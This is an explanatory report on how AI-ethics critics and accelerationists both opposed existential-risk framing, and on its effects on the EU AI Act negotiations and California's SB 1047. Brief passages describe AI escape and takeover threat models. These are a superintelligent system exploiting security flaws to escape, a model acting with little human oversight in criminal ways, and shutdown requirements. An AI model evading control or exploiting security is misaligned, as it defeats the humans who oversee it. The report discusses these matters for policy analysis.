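# The split between AI-ethics critics and accelerationists after their shared opposition to existential-risk framing

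## Two groups against one idea: what ethics critics and accelerationists shared in 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024 two groups that agreed on little else attacked the idea that AI policy should be mainly about preventing human extinction. Researchers and rights organisations who study the harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring and discriminatory policing, said the idea drew attention away from those harms. Technology investors and founders who wanted AI built as fast as possible said it gave governments an excuse for rules they did not want. In early 2025 the US government, and later the European Union, began to repeal, delay or block AI rules, including rules these critics of present harms had asked for. The researchers and rights organisations then faced the awkward question of whether they had helped their opponents and whether they regretted it.

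### The three camps

"Ethics critics" here means researchers and digital-rights or civil-rights groups who work on present harms of AI and reject existential-risk framing, which treats AI policy chiefly as a matter of preventing human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The best known is probably Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company dismissed her in 2020 and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Others include the linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* places Gebru in a wider group of "reformers", with Safiya Umoja Noble, Rumman Chowdhury and Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Many people in AI ethics never attacked existential-risk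 framing, so the label covers only part of the field.

Accelerationists are investors, founders, writers and officials who want AI built and deployed as fast as possible and who oppose most AI-specific regulation. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), is the accelerationist critics quote most. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) also counts the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, among them. He writes that accelerationists fear excessive caution and overregulation will slow or stop the progress that human flourishing depends on. Some of them call their movement "effective accelerationism", or e/acc.

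Safety advocates, whom their opponents call "doomers", want policy to address catastrophic or extinction risks from advanced AI. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks; Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI); and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Häggström says he mostly sympathizes with this group, which is relevant to his judgments of the other two groups.

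### How extinction risk reached the agenda

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 the following March. That same month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) recounts that it also drew sharp criticism from researchers who were themselves trying to reduce the harms of AI. In May the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In November the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning of possible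 catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, a concern previously held mostly by specialists.

### Three arguments and their opposite conclusions

Both groups complained in similar terms that the risk was speculative. Whittaker called it "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Häggström counts among the ethicists, called it "just science fiction" at the Munk Debate of June 2023, where she and LeCun argued against Bengio and Tegmark. Bristow and colleagues collect the critics' reasons for such remarks: safety advocates did not explain how AI would cause a catastrophe, assigned probabilities to one without evidence, and relied on a faulty analogy with nuclear weapons.

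Andreessen framed the point as one about scientific method. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks the views of well-known figures into numbered premises, he claims that arguments for existential risk contain nothing anyone could test or falsify. The analysis contrasts him with Yudkowsky, who does offer a mechanism: developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, and a sufficiently intelligent system could exploit human and machine weaknesses in their security. "Untestable" is therefore too strong, although a specific scenario still falls short of evidence that it will happen. Häggström adds that the science-fiction charge is weak on its own, since the 1969 moon landing would have sounded like science fiction in 1920.

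The two groups agreed less about hype than they seemed to. Ethics critics meant that companies and safety advocates exaggerated what AI could do, and they saw talk of extinction as a form of advertising. In Bristow and colleagues' synthesis of the critics' writings, such talk suggests that a firm's product is immensely powerful, attracts recruits who want important work, and encourages investment. Accelerationists could hardly say that AI's powers were exaggerated, because their whole case rests on those powers. Andreessen expects AI to multiply human intelligence and help cure diseases, but he thought the fear of it was overblown. Both groups were dismissive, but their forecasts were incompatible, and the great advance in AI capabilities since then counts more against the ethics critics' forecast.

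The argument about regulatory capture, meaning rules shaped by or for the companies they are meant to restrain, had two parts, and accelerationists shared only the one about competition. Schneier on Security argued that the rules Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were asking for would be expensive to follow and would probably protect the leading companies against start-ups. Andreessen had made much the same charge in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, where he compared executives who ask for AI rules to bootleggers profiting from Prohibition. His interest in the issue as an investor in start-ups does not by itself make the charge wrong.

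Only the ethics critics argued that a company can look responsible by asking for rules on hypothetical future systems while avoiding rules on the products it sells now. Bristow and colleagues report that critics listed low pay, stolen data, privacy and copyright among the issues that dropped out of the conversation as a result. Schneier on Security pointed to Europe, where large US firms pleaded for their general-purpose AI to be exempt from the tightest rules. Accelerationists have no reason to make this part of the argument, because its remedy is more regulation.

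| Shared argument | What ethics critics concluded | What accelerationists concluded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is speculative | Regulate the uses of AI that already hurt people, and enforce existing law | Do not restrict development over a claim that nobody can test |
| The talk is hype | Discount what companies say about their products and hold them to account for what the products do | Ignore the fear and build faster |
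| Large firms use it to capture regulation | Curb corporate power, with binding rules and more transparency | Do not regulate, since rules protect incumbents from start-ups |

The middle column is a simplification. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) describe critical AI scholarship as favouring regulation and influencing the EU's main AI law, the AI Act, but they also find that some scholars are fatalistic, believing the harms lie so deep in existing institutions that reform is futile. Schneier on Security, which broadly sides with the reformers, called for something more concrete than either position, including a publicly directed AI project to compete with the private ones.

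Ethics critics also argued that focusing on extinction took attention and money away from present harms, an argument accelerationists did not need. Häggström looked for evidence and found two preliminary studies, both of which suggested the opposite. Erich Grunewald tracked several measures of attention and resources after the two open letters of 2023 and found that AI ethics gained substantially over the rest of the year. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first read about safety concerns showed more support for addressing ethics problems. Other events in 2023 could explain Grunewald's result, and support in a survey may not lead to legislation. Still, no data at the time justified the confidence with which ethics critics made their claim. Häggström also expected to find both camps telling each other to be quiet, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

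### Andreessen's manifesto and the TESCREAL paper

The table shows that the two groups disagreed over remedies, and two texts show how little they thought of each other. Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. Fortune (2023) described it as a 5,000-word sequel to his June essay and a defence of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. Andreessen argued, roughly, that AI can prevent deaths from many common causes, including car crashes and pandemics, so anyone who slows it down lets people die whom it would have saved. He concluded that this "is a form of murder", a phrase 404 Media put at the top of its report.

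Andreessen then named his enemies, which he insisted were bad ideas and not bad people. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) reprinted the list. It begins with "existential risk" and also includes "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics", "risk management", sustainability and the precautionary principle. He called these names for a "mass demoralization campaign" lasting six decades. Ethics critics who had spent that summer ridiculing the extinction letters would have found their own profession on the same list as the people who wrote them. Axios thought the list spoiled a strong case about the harm of delay. Andreessen Horowitz evidently did not regret it. In January 2026 the firm reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a conversation about the essay, with an introduction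 presenting it as a challenge to prevailing pessimism.

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres divided the camps differently in "The TESCREAL bundle," published in April 2024 in the online journal First Monday's issue *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to push human beings past their biological limits. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar or hour, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. The others are related movements that look forward to radical technological change or try to improve human reasoning.

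Jaiswal (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, written for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Gebru and Torres trace the seven TESCREAL ideologies through transhumanism to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They argue that the communities overlap, that discriminatory attitudes and a fixation on IQ persist in them, and that billionaires close to them have supplied tens of billions of dollars. They say the promise of utopia and the fear of apocalypse both come from this source and both support the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do practically any intellectual task. They also argue, in what may be the strongest part of the paper, that nobody can design proper tests for a system with no defined purpose, so a machine meant to do everything cannot be made safe in the way a bridge or a drug can. In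 their view, calling the work "safety" lets the companies avoid answering for harms they have already caused. They want developers to build systems with narrow, defined purposes instead.

On this account, doomers and accelerationists are disagreeing within a shared ideology. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's statement about effective accelerationists and effective altruists that "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical." Events in November 2023 made this look plausible to some. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Writing in Prospect, Ethan Zuckerman described this as a contest between the two schools and complained that it left out questions of justice and representation. He also noted that Andreessen had cheerfully called himself a "TESCREAList."

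The paper has drawn serious criticism. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, questioned whether the label helps anyone understand the race to build AI. Häggström objected to how Gebru and Torres treat their evidence. They quote Hinton saying that digital intelligence threatens humanity more seriously than bias does, but omit the end of the sentence, where he says that people need to confront bias urgently. Bristow and colleagues argue more calmly that a research field can have objectionable origins and still do valuable work. Gebru and Torres themselves acknowledge uncertainty about how many AI developers hold these views. The genealogy does explain why some laboratory heads could sign a statement on extinction and keep racing, a pattern Häggström concedes. But it is a poor guide to policy because it groups people who want to halt the building of AGI with people who regard delay as murder.

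The argument has lasted all the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness, uses it to explain why AI companies' published risk frameworks contain so little about discrimination.

### Bender's objection, and how uniform the camps were

By mid-2023 journalists and researchers had begun to describe ethics and safety as two halves of a divided movement. Bender answered in July with a post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical", in which she denied that the two had ever been united. Bristow and colleagues cite the post among writings that found nothing of value in the safety literature, and quote its remark that AI would probably hurt the elite only after it had hurt "everyone else on the planet". She has a good case on the history, since Bristow and colleagues trace ethics work to research on algorithmic bias, critical theory and the social study of science, and safety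 work to problems of control theory and, later, to a community formed around existential risk. The two could look alike from outside. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, said that months earlier he had thought the two terms were near-synonyms.

Although the two camps have separate origins, neither is uniform. *Views on AI aren't binary*, which Bristow and colleagues first posted in December 2023 and revised in September 2024, argues that the two-camp picture is a caricature. They identify one real difference, which is how likely people think AI is to escape human control. Ethics critics, unlike safety advocates, generally consider this risk negligible for the foreseeable future. Much else follows from that estimate, including how urgent the matter is and what rules would be proportionate. But people in both camps distrust the technology companies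 and support many of the same policies, and views on open-source models or the race between countries don't follow the division between the camps. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references to protect the people involved, which suggests how bitter the dispute had become and makes parts of the account hard to check.

Even the number and membership of the camps vary by source. Schneier on Security calls its third faction "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China, and includes Altman among them, although he had signed the extinction statement with the safety advocates. Oldenburg and Papyshev use the same three camps as this section but compare only one text for each: a MIRI problem statement, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. They find that each text presents the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt its remedy, whether global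 controls, free markets or grassroots organising. Only DAIR treats a decision not to build something as a legitimate result. One document per camp is enough to describe the three positions well, but not to show how many people hold them.

Two larger studies count research papers, and their results support different conclusions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from ethics conferences and from safety researchers, and used an AI model to score how much each engaged with the other field. They classed 95.4% as disengaged, but this category includes papers that never mention the other field, so the figure measures silence much more than hostility. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright, and ethics papers were more likely to do so, while 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems. The public fight of 2023 evidently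 took place in newspapers and open letters, while most researchers continued their own work.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within either AI safety or AI ethics, and that 5% of papers supply more than 85% of the links between the two fields. Yet 51% of authors with at least two papers have work that touches both. The true share is probably lower, because the study labeled work by counting keywords and a single stray term can make a specialist's record look mixed, but even a much lower share would be hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

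### An overlap of arguments

Ethics critics and accelerationists shared a set of arguments, but there is little evidence of the common demands, joint campaigns or shared money that would suggest an organised alliance. Häggström considered each way of pairing two of the three camps against the third and found that people had suggested all of them. His example of ethics critics siding with accelerationists is the Munk Debate, where Mitchell and LeCun argued the same side of a motion for one evening. He calls the pairing awkward. They had to agree only that the existential risk was not real, and nobody asked them what the law should be.

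A standing alliance would also have had few goals to pursue. Ethics critics wanted legislators to act on AI already in use, and accelerationists wanted them to leave it alone, so a bill that satisfied one group would normally have angered the other. They could help each other only by opposing something, and that required no coordination, because a legislator who wanted a reason to drop a safety rule could take it from either group.

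Häggström wanted ethics and safety researchers to unite against the accelerationists, since both groups want companies to proceed with caution. He published that appeal in June 2024. In August, Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner warned in Lawfare that supporters of AI regulation could either find common ground or "be swept aside".

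## The EU AI Act negotiations of 2023: whether large models should be regulated at all

In 2023 the European Union's legislators had to decide whether their AI Act should place duties on the companies that build large AI models, or only on those that put AI to risky uses. The ethics critics wanted duties on the model builders. Opponents of those duties rarely dismissed the danger as science fiction, though they could have done so in response to that year's public letters warning of human extinction.

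### A law about uses

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI by how people use it. The Commission's *AI Act* page describes the four levels of risk that remain in the law. A few practices, such as social scoring, are illegal. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts CVs, marks exams or helps decide who gets a loan, may go on sale if the provider meets requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. People using chatbots and similar systems must be told that they are dealing with a machine. The law leaves nearly all other AI unregulated.

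A language model fits badly into this scheme because its developer does not know whether a customer will use it to write poems or to screen job applicants. The Commission's draft made the developer responsible only if it adapted the model for a high-risk use. Otherwise, the duties fell on whoever built a recruitment tool on top of the model.

Legislators were already working on this gap when ChatGPT appeared. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by the Brussels lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, reports that members of the European Parliament were debating general-purpose AI by the summer of 2022. Late that year the Council, which represents the member governments, proposed applying some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, but left the Commission to decide which ones. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry,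 told NBC Washington that the attention to ChatGPT had made the exemption more visible, though the exemption had always covered a wide range of other AI.

In March 2023 the two members leading Parliament's work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, suggested classing any system that writes complex text without human oversight as high-risk. The conservative Axel Voss objected that this would catch many activities "that are not risky at all", and Parliament dropped the idea. In June it settled on a separate set of duties, Article 28b, for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and which others can adapt to many tasks. Providers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. Providers of models that generate text or images would also have to disclose that the output was machine-generated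 and summarise the copyrighted material used in training. Most of the dispute over the next six months was about this article.

### The ethics critics' case for including the models

*Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"* (Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues, 2023) made the fullest argument for such duties. The AI Now Institute published this policy brief in April 2023 with more than 50 signatories. Ethics critics usually want regulators to look at how people use AI, but here they had to explain why that was not enough.

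They answered that some harms are in the model before anyone uses it. A model can absorb hatred of minorities from its training data, or memorise phone numbers and medical documents, and then carry these faults into every product that other companies build with it. Those companies usually cannot inspect the training data, so only the developer can repair the faults, even if the law holds the other companies responsible. Gebru and colleagues added that if duties begin at the point of use, a developer earns income from thousands of downstream applications without being responsible for any of them.

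Gebru and colleagues were particularly worried about a clause in the Council's text that would have released developers from their duties if they excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. They compared this with privacy notices, which companies publish and hardly anyone reads. They also asked for a definition that covered more than chatbots, including ordinary statistical models that a government might adapt to allocate welfare benefits. And they warned against fixing a short list of tests in law. A facial-recognition system can score well on a benchmark overall and do much worse on racial minorities, so a developer might pass the test and still sell a discriminatory product.

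European digital-rights groups supported duties on models but had other priorities. In July 2023 well over a hundred organisations signed Access Now's *A civil society statement on fundamental rights*, which European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International, AlgorithmWatch and others had helped to draft. A clear set of obligations for providers of general-purpose systems is the last of its eighteen demands, and most of the others concern police, borders, surveillance and the right to complain. These groups also did not think Parliament had gone too far. Sarah Chander of EDRi complained that its text covered foundation models only "to a limited extent" and was narrower than earlier drafts.

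### "Mandatory self-regulation"

European companies attacked Article 28b within weeks. At the end of June, more than 150 executives signed an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, subtitled "Europe's chance to rejoin the technological avant-garde". One of its initiators, Cédric O, had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs until 2022 and was now advising Mistral AI, a French start-up a few months old. Mistral's three founders signed, as did the heads of Siemens and Renault, and Yann LeCun of Meta. The signatories wanted the law to state broad principles and leave the details to a specialist regulator working "in dialogue with the economy".

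Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later traced how Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha gained access to their governments. Mistral had 22 employees. Within about two months of its founding, its representatives had met the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act, and the company was among the guests at a dinner with President Macron. Stanislas Polu of Dust, another start-up at that dinner, wrote afterwards that Macron had announced a measure based on something Polu had said the week before. O had taken a different view in office, telling a New York conference in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant a different framework from the American one. Aleph Alpha had twelve meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and insisted in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications, not models.

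Corporate Europe Observatory signed the rights groups' statement in July, so it is not a neutral source. Meetings do not prove influence, and both governments had their own reasons to want a national AI industry. But Polu had no motive to help the company's critics, and the German government adopted Aleph Alpha's distinction between models and applications.

*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), an informal paper that France, Germany and Italy circulated in November, is based on the view that the inherent risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". The three governments therefore opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to produce model cards, documents that describe a model's capabilities, limits, intended use and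 any studies of its biases. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first, but if developers repeatedly broke the transparency commitments and failed to correct the breaches, governments could set up sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* pointed out that a rule is either mandatory or self-regulation. In the AI4People Institute's *Urging the Approval of the EU AI Act* (2023), a letter to the leaders of the three countries, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and other AI-ethics scholars wrote that codes of conduct are insufficient even when mandatory, and that relying on them rewards companies that gamble by not investing in robust codes. The letter does not discuss the dispute over extinction.

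### Competitiveness did the work

None of the main public texts against the duties contains a rebuttal of fears of extinction. The executives' letter comes nearest, with a remark that "we know very little about the real risks" of generative AI. But the signatories gave this as a reason for flexible rules, and they also called for safety testing before new models come out. They objected to compliance costs, liability, and the prospect of companies and investors leaving for other countries. RTÉ noticed that LeCun had signed the letter, while Hinton and Bengio, his fellow "godfathers of AI", had signed letters warning of extinction. The executives' letter does not attack those warnings, though readers who knew LeCun's views might have expected it to.

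The three governments wrote about innovation, administrative burden and Europe's place in "the global race of AI". DigitalEurope's *Joint statement* (2023), from industry associations, opened with the complaint that only 8% of European companies used AI and barely 3% of the world's AI "unicorns" (private start-ups worth over a billion dollars) came from the EU.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, made a more technical case. In a November statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He compared language models with the programming language C, which people can use to write malware and which nobody regulates. He also said that nothing in the models' behaviour justified a change in the rules, a claim about danger as well as legal method. That claim was bold, because Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe*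 (2023) had reported in October that Mistral's first model would explain in detail how to make a bomb, a request that the leading chatbots refused. Mensch replied that Mistral had deliberately left out filters and that application makers were responsible for safe distribution. This argument was about misuse of an existing product. Mensch does think little of talk about superhuman AI, and Hogg's *Mistral boss says tech CEOs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans* (2025) reported that he finds it "very religious", but his case against the Act did not depend on that opinion. An economy minister who wants a national champion can likewise oppose a rule without holding any view on superintelligence.

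The claim about burden was weaker than it sounded. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, listed disclosures similar to Parliament's and estimated the cost of each. It rated most as "minimal", because developers already keep the information for their own purposes, and only the data sources, the summary of the data and the account of risks as "some cost". The estimates exclude legal costs, which matter when the disclosures concern copyrighted data. Stanford CRFM also reported that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. When a model's developer is exempt from duties, those duties fall on the small firms that build on the model. Mistral and Aleph Alpha were speaking for the very few start-ups that trained models.

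In these negotiations, the complaint about extinction talk came from supporters of regulation. In *Byte by byte*, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that existential risk had been useful to large technology companies because it gave them access to politicians and distracted from present harms. Its own documents lend this some support. Google told governments in September that the rules should cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. In October Microsoft asked for a law "focusing only on the most capable category of models". Such a focus can narrow a law, but days later Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced models too, so it evidently wanted fewer rules of any kind. Corporate Europe Observatory drew the ethics critics' usual conclusion, that the Act should be stronger, so its argument was of little use to anyone who wanted to drop Article 28b.

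### Safety advocates wanted the same clause

The signatories of the AI Now brief are surprising given the quarrels of that spring. Gebru and Meredith Whittaker signed, but so did Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement a month later, and several researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, including Markus Anderljung and Lennart Heim. Häggström also signed, more than a year before he publicly urged the two camps to unite.

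The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter calling for a pause, made its own proposals in July. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) backed Article 28b and asked legislators to extend it to all general-purpose systems. It preferred the Council's broad definition, as the AI Now brief had, and rejected the disclaimer loophole for the same reason. It cited discrimination against marginalised groups as well as chemical, biological and cyber weapons. In November the institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* answered the three governments with an argument Gebru could have made, that if the training data are biased, the outputs will discriminate whatever the maker of the final product does. Stanford CRFM, mapping positions on 1 December, found AI Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Future of Life Institute all arguing for requirements "across the ideological spectrum". Bengio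 said that exempting foundation models went against "the spirit of doing the AI Act in the first place".

In effect, the two camps wanted the same clause but with different requirements in it. Brakel and Uuk wanted outside assessors to examine models before release, and developers to check who their customers were and what those customers did with the model. They were also thinking of future systems that might act on their own or plan over long periods. Gebru and colleagues wanted training data to be documented and civil society to have a say in how developers test models. These aims are compatible in principle, but they compete when a regulator with limited staff has to choose which risks to examine first.

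### What the negotiators agreed

By October the negotiators were considering tiered rules, with the heaviest duties on the most capable models. Spain, which chaired the Council, supported this, but France, Germany and Italy rejected it in their joint paper. Agence Europe reported that Parliament's side would accept a code of conduct only alongside some binding duties. The talks stalled until a final session of more than 36 hours, which ended in a deal on 8 December.

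The agreement, which became law in 2024, divides general-purpose models by how much computation was used to train them. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) is capable enough to pose "systemic risk". The Commission can also put a smaller model in that group for other reasons, such as its number of users. Open models, which anyone may freely download, use and modify, get lighter treatment, but CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, notes that this exemption stops applying at the high-impact threshold.

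| Type of general-purpose model | What its provider must do |
| --- | --- |
| Closed, without systemic risk | Document the model, inform companies that build on it, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data |
| Open, without systemic risk | Follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data |
| With systemic risk, open or closed | All the duties of a closed model, plus evaluation, adversarial testing, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |

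A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, would need 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 operations, or 1.2 × 10^25, just above the threshold. Mistral's first model had 7 billion parameters, so it would have needed about 240 trillion tokens to reach it. In March 2024 Corporate Europe Observatory counted only one system in the world above the threshold, GPT-4.

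Using computation as the measure suited safety advocates better than ethics critics, because it is a rough proxy for a model's capabilities and ethics critics care more about its effects on people. Stanford CRFM had proposed assigning models to tiers by their impact on society, for instance by how many users or high-risk systems depend on them. Under the final rule, a model below the computation threshold stays in the lower tier even if thousands of employers use it to screen applicants, unless the Commission decides otherwise.

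Safety advocates therefore got much of what they had asked for, at least for the largest models. Ethics critics gained transparency and copyright duties for nearly all models, an improvement on the 2021 draft, but lost the fundamental-rights checks that Parliament had wanted for foundation models in general. The law professor Philipp Hacker had signed the executives' letter in June, but the day after the deal he judged the minimum standards too thin and wanted rules on cybersecurity, content moderation and safety for every foundation model (Hacker, 2023). The Act's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, so its effect depends heavily on who applies it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, reported that many officials in the safety unit of the Commission's AI Office have links to effective altruism and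 that the movement's focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there.

Mistral and Aleph Alpha did not get self-regulation, but they found the result acceptable. Mistral's Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha said it was "fine" after improvements "on the finish line". Mistral later supported a two-year pause, however, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025), a year before the EU postponed the high-risk rules.

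### What rights groups lost on surveillance

EPIC's *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023) names large models and police use of biometric surveillance as two issues that held up the final month of talks. Rights groups had campaigned much harder on surveillance. They had asked for a complete ban on remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features) in public places. They wanted the ban to cover live cameras and old recordings, and to apply to companies as well as the police.

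The Act's ban on biometric identification covers only live use by law enforcement, with exceptions that include searches for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes. Legal experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* called this an "in-principle prohibition". Police may search recorded footage under certain conditions, but La Quadrature du Net complained in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that officials had gutted those conditions in "technical" talks after the deal, although Spain had promised no substantive changes. The ban on emotion recognition covers workplaces and schools but not police stations or borders. In European AI Fund's *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, Daniel Leufer of Access Now said a leaked version of the ban on predictive policing was too vague to stop any existing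 system. Amnesty International added that European companies could still export systems that the Act makes illegal at home.

Companies also kept the ability to exempt their own systems from the high-risk category, subject to some conditions, if they judge that the systems pose no significant risk. More than a hundred organisations had opposed this as a dangerous loophole, and Parliament's own lawyers had criticised it. Rights groups won some protections, including a duty on public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most high-risk systems. EDRi's statement *EU AI Act* (2023) acknowledged such gains but concluded that the Act had not put people and their rights "front and center".

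Member governments wanted biometric technology for their police forces and had pressed for exceptions throughout the negotiations, so Parliament's defeat on biometrics had little to do with start-ups or extinction. Parliament's negotiators may have conceded on surveillance to save the rules on models, since both were negotiated in the same session, but the timing alone does not prove that they made this trade.

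## California's SB 1047 in 2024: a safety bill vetoed with an argument about real-world use

In 2024 California's legislature faced the question that had divided Brussels, whether to regulate large AI models or what people do with them. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco, regulated the models and dealt only with catastrophes. Its opponents argued that legislators were worrying about hypothetical dangers while AI was already harming people, an argument that opponents of the EU's model rules had hardly used. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and some of his reasons sounded much like the ethics critics' arguments.

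### What the bill required, and of whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The computing threshold was ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The bill also applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending over $10 million.

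The bill would have required developers to guard against "critical harms". It defined these as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be crimes if a person did them; and other harms of comparable gravity. The definition covered attacks far short of extinction, but almost certainly not a hiring tool that turned away thousands of qualified applicants because of their race.

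Under the bill, a developer needed cybersecurity protections, a way to shut down every copy of the model it controlled, and a written safety protocol before training a model. It had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one. Starting in 2026, an outside auditor would check compliance each year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours and could not punish employees who reported dangers.

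If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computation used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model whose training computation cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and $30 million.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists three co-sponsors of Wiener's bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund was the political arm of the group behind the 2023 extinction statement, Encode Justice was a youth organisation, and Economic Security California Action was a progressive group interested in corporate power. This last group complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both the cloud computing and the large models that smaller firms needed. The April version of the bill addressed this with rules on transparent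 pricing and a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute. The final version kept the cluster, subject to funding, but dropped the pricing rules. It also created a nine-member board with seats for industry, open-source developers, and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, but reserved none for civil-rights or labour groups.

### The opponents

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) was the bill's loudest opponent. In *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, Midha (2024), a partner at the firm, called the safety concerns "largely science fiction" and wanted "zero liability at the model layer", with legislators regulating "specific high-risk applications and malicious end users" instead. In an August letter to Wiener, a16z (2024) added that American law normally leaves developers alone until they offer a product to the public, and that statutes already forbid bioweapons and large cyberattacks.

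The firm also argued that start-ups would soon come under the bill, because training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that used 3 × 10^25 operations for one model would pass 10^26 in about ten months. This was a reasonable worry about a fixed threshold. But a16z also counted three existing models as over the bill's lower threshold, which applied only to fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. Lovely (2024), in *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, asked why a start-up that could pay over $100 million for a training run could not also pay for basic safety tests.

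The large companies made similar objections. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) quotes letters from Meta, which predicted that the bill would "deter AI innovation in California", and Google, which said it would make the state one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. OpenAI told Wiener that serious AI risks were a matter of national security and so should be left to the federal government. This opposition weakened one of the accelerationists' own arguments. Midha had called the bill "blatant regulatory capture", but Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the supporters' side, points out that three of the firms that were supposed to profit from the bill opposed it.

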